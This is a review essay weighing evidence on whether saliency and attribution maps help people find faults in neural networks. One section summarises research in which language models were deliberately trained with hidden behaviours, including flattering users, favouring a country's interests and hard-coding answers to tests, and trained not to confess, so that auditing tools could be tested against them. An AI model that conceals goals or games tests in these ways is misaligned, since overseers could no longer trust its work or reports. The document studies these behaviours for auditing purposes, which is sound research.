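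The methods did not reveal mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared an image's maps from two networks, one trained on its correct label and one on its wrong label. The maps looked alike, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. The faulty network may be part of the reason. It reached 93.2% accuracy on its training set, which suggests that it had not learned many of the wrong labels, and in that case a faithful map should barely change. A tool that works with examples rather than heatmaps gave at least a usable result in a small side trial. The researchers ranked training images by their influence on the model, and on average had to check 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled one.

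In the tests with reset weights, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods did not depend on the upper layers, as in 2018. To test unfamiliar inputs, Adebayo and colleagues took pictures of clothing and compared the gradient maps from a network trained on clothing with those from a network trained on handwritten digits. The maps' rankings of the pixels were unrelated (correlation 0.001), but the maps looked similar (SSIM 0.7), so a person judging by eye could easily miss that the wrong model was in use.

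They then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs, the model's predicted breeds and one method's attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
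| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the models with random labels, reset weights or unfamiliar breeds, but said they did so because the predicted breeds were wrong. The paper concludes that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions".

The results for misleading backgrounds are more favourable to the maps. Those models were shown images with the expected backgrounds, so most of their predictions were presumably right and did not reveal the fault. Yet the median rating fell from 4 to 2 with gradient and SmoothGrad maps, and most people said that the map did not highlight what they expected. With integrated gradients, the average rating rose slightly, from 2.8 to 3.1. So some maps may have helped people to doubt a bad model while others didn't. This is uncertain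 because no group worked without maps, and a careful participant might have become suspicious just from seeing a Chihuahua against a blue sky. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people may rely less on predicted labels in tasks they know nothing about.

### Can maps tell a faulty model from a normal one?

Denain and Steinhardt set a task closer to auditing. They collected 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50 and compared them with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seed. They tested four attribution methods and Caricatures, a synthesis technique that draws an exaggerated picture of what a layer responds to in an image. For a given image, let *z* be the suspect model's map, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the normal models' maps, and *d* a measure of how different two pictures look. The anomaly score is

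$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

If the normal maps differ from one another by 0.20 on average and the suspect model's map differs from them by 0.30, the score is 1.5. A method detects a faulty model if the model's average score over 50 images is higher than that of every normal model.

Ten of the models had faults that affected their behaviour on most images, such as training on very noisy pictures. All five methods caught nearly all of these. That isn't worth much by Casper's standard, since most of the ten also had visibly lower accuracy and an ordinary test would have exposed them. The other 14 had subtler faults, and the methods detected far fewer:

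| Fault (number of models) | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trojan (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some training images (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these counts depend on which network is used to compute *d*. Guided Backpropagation's count for trojans was 4 with the first network Denain and Steinhardt used, 1 with the second, and 5 with the third. The failures on the missing classes and blurred faces varied less.

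They also tested whether the anomaly score picks out the images on which a faulty model misbehaves. They report the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. On trojans, all four attribution methods scored at least 0.94, and Caricatures mostly did much worse. On blurred faces, the attribution methods scored between 0.76 and 0.87. For missing classes, most results were close to chance, and on the printed numbers only integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did reasonably well.

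The maps succeeded on trojans, but the test lacks a trivial baseline. A trigger changes the model's answer on nearly every image, so comparing the predicted labels with those of the normal models would probably find the same images. This comparison should also find most images from a missing class, where the maps were little help, because the faulty model is always wrong on them.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy. Half of their trojans came from altering 30–50% of the training data, and the tests provided a dozen normal copies for comparison, which real auditors rarely have. They therefore argue that failing such tests is strong evidence against a method, while passing them is weak evidence for it. By that reasoning, the paper supports Casper's claim of poor performance fairly well for subtle faults, but it contradicts any general claim that attribution methods can't respond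 to a trojan.

### Planted faults in language models

Researchers now use planted faults mainly to test tools on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. Such a test is expensive, and researchers cannot repeat it with people who already know the answer.

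In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead of the human teams and 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each into the base model in four ways. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

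With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write many varied openings of raw text for the target to continue, and it needs no access to the target's internals. On average, tools that read or alter the internals helped on the easiest models but slightly reduced success on the models most strongly trained against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have. None of the tools was a feature attribution method, so the results don't directly test attribution. But Casper wants every tool to beat simple alternatives such as chatting with the model, and several sophisticated tools failed to do so.

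Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Scoring a tool only by whether its output contains the clue, as the trojan benchmark did for attribution, would miss this failure.

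How researchers plant a fault also matters a great deal. Across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Having them continue raw text worked especially well, probably because it resembles their training.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, gives evidence that many planted faults do not resemble natural ones. They compared the activations of 33 planted models with those of the original models on unrelated text, and could tell from the differences what the extra training had been about. They consider such traces "artificially strong" compared with those of ordinary training, which mixes many goals, and advise researchers to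 mix as much unrelated data as possible into the extra training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that interpretability results on planted models depend strongly on how the models were trained.

Casper's trojans may have a similar weakness. A sticker that flips a classifier's answer on at least 85% of images is a much clearer cause than, say, a partial reliance on snow to recognise wolves. Failing to find the sticker counts against a method, but a method that finds it might still miss a less obvious cause like the snow.

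Two recent papers try to make tests with planted faults fairer. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural a model with a planted fault looks, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish its written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's. If the model looked perfectly natural, the classifier would be right only 50% of the time. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five faulty models with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers. If a tool flags both models, it has detected the extra training rather than the fault. The controls don't make the faults more natural, though, because each faulty model still learned one specific bad behaviour from examples chosen to teach it.

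## Experiments with people and the comparison with plain examples

Casper's deepest objection to attribution is that even accurate maps would add little. Tests with random weights or planted triggers cannot settle this, because it concerns what people gain from a map that is right. Written out in steps, the argument in EIS IV is:

1. An attribution map describes how a model handled an input that somebody already has.
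2. Whoever has that input can study it directly, by comparing it with other inputs and the model's outputs for them.
3. So a map reveals nothing about those inputs that direct study could not.
4. A map also reveals little about off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the available data.
5. Therefore maps are not very useful.

The weak step is from 3 to 5. An index contains only what is already in the book, but it saves a lot of reading. A saliency map might likewise help people understand the same examples faster or more accurately. To test this, researchers can show people the same examples and outputs with and without maps, and compare how well they understand the model.

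### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers often measure this understanding by simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran such tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics. One model judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

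In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's prediction, and had to predict the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so people could not succeed just by knowing the right answer.

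Of the five types of explanation, LIME was the most clearly an attribution method. It fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on variations of the input and uses the coefficients as scores. On the personal records, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71% without explanations. On the film reviews, it raised accuracy by about 1 point, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8.6 to +10.6.

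EIS IV cites this study as evidence that the methods rarely help people predict a model's behavior. That is a fair summary of the results, but the interval is too wide to rule out a useful effect on text. The one success may also be due to chance, since ten comparisons would produce at least one result this strong roughly 13% of the time even if none of the five explanations had any effect on either kind of data.

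Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions, which supports Casper's low opinion of evaluating explanations by intuition.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticised this design in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* because everyone saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the gain. Practice probably contributed little, since two of the other explanations raised accuracy on the same records by less than 2 points. Their own experiment avoids the problem by assigning different people to each condition, and is the most direct test of the weak step.

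They recruited 1,150 people online. Each participant saw three sets of five images with the model's predictions, and after each set predicted its output on seven new images without maps. One group never saw any maps. Another saw maps of what stands out in an image to the eye, which had nothing to do with the model, in case any heatmap makes people pay more attention. The remaining groups saw maps from one of six attribution methods. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds for some of the groups:

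| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolves and huskies, with misleading backgrounds | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Two similar families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Two species of fox that the model often confuses | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

The wolf result contradicts the reply that anyone looking through the photographs would notice the snow. After 15 photographs, people without maps correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time, compared with 84% for people with Grad-CAM maps. But the participants were laypeople who spent five to eight minutes on the task. An engineer who could sort a thousand photographs by the model's output might well find the snow without maps. The experiment therefore shows that maps can save time and reduce the number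 of examples people need, but it leaves open whether maps help a patient expert.

None of the six methods helped participants with the fox task. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which regions of an image the model relies on, but not which features it uses within them. If the model tells two foxes apart by the shape of their ears, the map highlights the ears on both. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

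The methods that helped people most did not score best on a standard automatic test, which deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures the drop in the model's confidence. The relation between test scores and helpfulness was weak and possibly negative. Binder and colleagues' blurring test works in a similar way, so a good score on it may not mean that people would find the map useful.

### Heatmaps against similar pictures

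*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) had already reported a comparison with exemplar analysis close to the one Casper thought was missing. The final version of the trojan benchmark by Casper and colleagues cites the paper as a case where attribution did worse than examples.

In the main experiment, 320 people saw an image with a classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, while others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The images came either from ImageNet in general or only from its dog breeds, and a third of each set were adversarial.

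| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and a map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar images beat those shown Grad-CAM maps by a statistically significant margin. On dogs, people shown either similar images or Extremal Perturbation maps, which highlight the small set of pixels that best supports the label, did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have given a score of about 67%, higher than any group's score on dogs. The benchmark's citation of this study is therefore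 correct for ImageNet but not for dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the similar images by their distance from the input in the classifier's last convolutional layer, so these images also carried information about the model and were not plain examples. Before each question, every participant, including those given heatmaps, saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The experiment therefore compares two additions to plain examples, heatmaps and similar images, and on the full ImageNet set Grad-CAM heatmaps added almost nothing.

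Maps did better on ordinary photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, people's accuracy was 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. But the map made without the classifier also helped, so some of the gain probably came from drawing people's eyes to the object. Among 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar images scored 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps scored 68.0%. This suggests that similar images helped the researchers more, but the sample is very small.

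*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that included a baseline without maps, 55% found that the maps helped, 70% found no effect and 30% found that they made performance worse. The percentages overlap because many studies reported different results for different conditions. Maps were most consistently useful for detecting bugs and biases. They rarely helped people classify images, even doctors reading scans or experts looking for mines in sonar images.

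This pattern fits the wolves and the foxes, and it favours attribution on the task Casper cares about. But the evidence is weaker than it looks from the counts. Müller counts Adebayo and colleagues' user study of dog-breed classifiers as showing a benefit, although it had no group without maps. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, and only four tested AI experts. In interviews, professional developers described maps as useful for debugging, but some stopped looking for more bugs once they had seen signs of one in a few maps.

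Researchers have since extended simulatability tests to language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues, who found that explanations of generated text helped more on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge. The 2026 paper also warns that language models used in place of human participants can make predictions without using the explanations, in which case a correct prediction is not evidence that the explanation would help a person.

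### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some of these failures may have a mathematical cause. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that have both completeness, the property that Sundararajan and colleagues wanted, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages over the orders in which features could be switched on.

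With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Model | Score | Slope at the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x/2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(x, 3 - x)$ | 1 | −1 |

The score and the gradient measure different things. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether raising the feature slightly would raise the output, lower it or do nothing, while the gradient distinguishes all three cases. Sundararajan and colleagues used the middle function to show the gradient failing, but its gradient of zero correctly indicates that a small change to the feature's current value would have no effect.

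The theorem generalises this. Suppose a person wants to tell two possible behaviours near an input apart, such as rising and falling, using only a complete and linear method's score for that feature. For any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting the second, each for the model where that chance is lowest. No rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 for both.

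The proof requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of values the person is asking about, as a black image usually does. It also requires a family of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with whatever behaviour elsewhere produces the chosen score. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second requirement.

The theorem doesn't apply to methods without these properties, such as the plain gradient, and it leaves open whether training ever produces the awkward models it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to judge whether a feature mattered and which way to change it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images. However,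 the image test covered only single pixels, and people use heatmaps to learn about regions, so it is weak evidence about whether a highlighted patch of snow matters.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose a model's output changes no faster than its input, and the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect in one feature 92% of the time. For ten pixels changed together, the same approach needs about 20,000 trials. This supports Casper's preference for studying the model directly, but it requires editing inputs, not just looking through existing examples. Occlusion, the best attribution method in the trojan benchmark, is a crude version of this approach.

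Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rely on different members of a correlated pair, a faithful ranking has to change when one model replaces the other, so it cannot be stable. This matters for a lender who retrains a model every month, but less for an engineer who is debugging one particular network and wants to know what it relies on.

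### Faults that people found with maps

Casper credits attribution with only one success, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They then paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss, so they could train it on those failures.

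The contractors' tool highlighted the words, or parts of words, where the gradient of the classifier's output was largest. Clicking on one brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score. The contractor kept changing words and checking the new score until the classifier rated the text safe even though it still described an injury. In one successful example, a character who has lost a hand insists that nothing is wrong, and the only hint of the injury is the reply "It's your only one!"

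The tool cut the average time to find a failure from 20 minutes to 13, and from 44 minutes to 26 against a classifier trained on earlier failures. This is an exception to step 4 of the argument, because the contractors started from existing text and reached failures that no dataset contained. Casper called it impressive but noted that it took a lot of human effort and searched only near existing examples. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to do the contractors' job, without success.

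The highlighting may not have contributed much to the result. Ziegler and colleagues tested it only together with the list of replacements, which was produced by running the classifier on each candidate and needed no attribution. A group with the list but no highlighting would have separated the two effects.

EIS IV does not mention an earlier and in some ways better case. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public photo set. For some pictures of horses, the maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where a tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a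 Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

The tag was visible in the photographs, so examples alone could have revealed it. Someone who sorted the horse pictures by the classifier's score might have noticed that the tag was concentrated among the highest-scoring ones. But the dataset had been public for years, and according to Lapuschkin and colleagues nobody had noticed the tag. The classifier's high test accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers used the map to decide where to look, then proved that the tag mattered by cutting and pasting it, so attribution and direct study worked best together.

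In another case, a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added to make each picture square. Looking through the original photographs could not have revealed this, because the padding isn't in them. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes and missed it. They found it only when an algorithm grouped similar heatmaps and the aeroplane maps fell into unusually distinct clusters. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

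A third case supports Casper's critique. A network playing Atari Pinball learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, but anyone watching the game could have seen that the network never used them.

The padding result also shows that attribution scores can be useful without anyone reading them individually. This is also true of the training penalty on attribution maps, which Casper accepts as an indirect use and which looking at examples can't replace.

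The argument also hardly applies to attributing a language model's answer to its context. If a model answers a question from fifty pages of documents, removing one passage at a time shows which passages most affect the answer. The reader can then check those passages first, though a passage may affect the answer without supporting it. Looking at the model's answers to other questions would not identify these passages.

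### Explaining one decision to the person affected

Casper's example of a possible role in governance is Recital 71 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The recital states that people subject to certain automated decisions should be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create binding duties by themselves.

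Step 2 of the argument fails for a rejected loan applicant, who can't do exemplar analysis because they have only one decision and usually no access to the model or to other people's applications. The lender could do it, but a list of how the model treated other customers would not explain this decision very well and would raise privacy problems.

Whether an attribution method would help depends on what the applicant wants to know. If they want to know how to get the loan next time, the impossibility theorem applies directly. A positive score for income from SHAP or integrated gradients does not mean that a higher income would improve their chances, as the function $\min(x, 3 - x)$ shows. The lender could instead run the model again with a higher income and report the result. If the applicant suspects discrimination, a score of zero for ethnicity does not prove that the model ignores it.

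Complete methods are better suited to explaining why this application scored lower than a reference case, such as a typical approved application, because their attributions add up to exactly that difference in score. The lender would also have to disclose the reference case, because choosing a different one could change which features seem to have caused the rejection.
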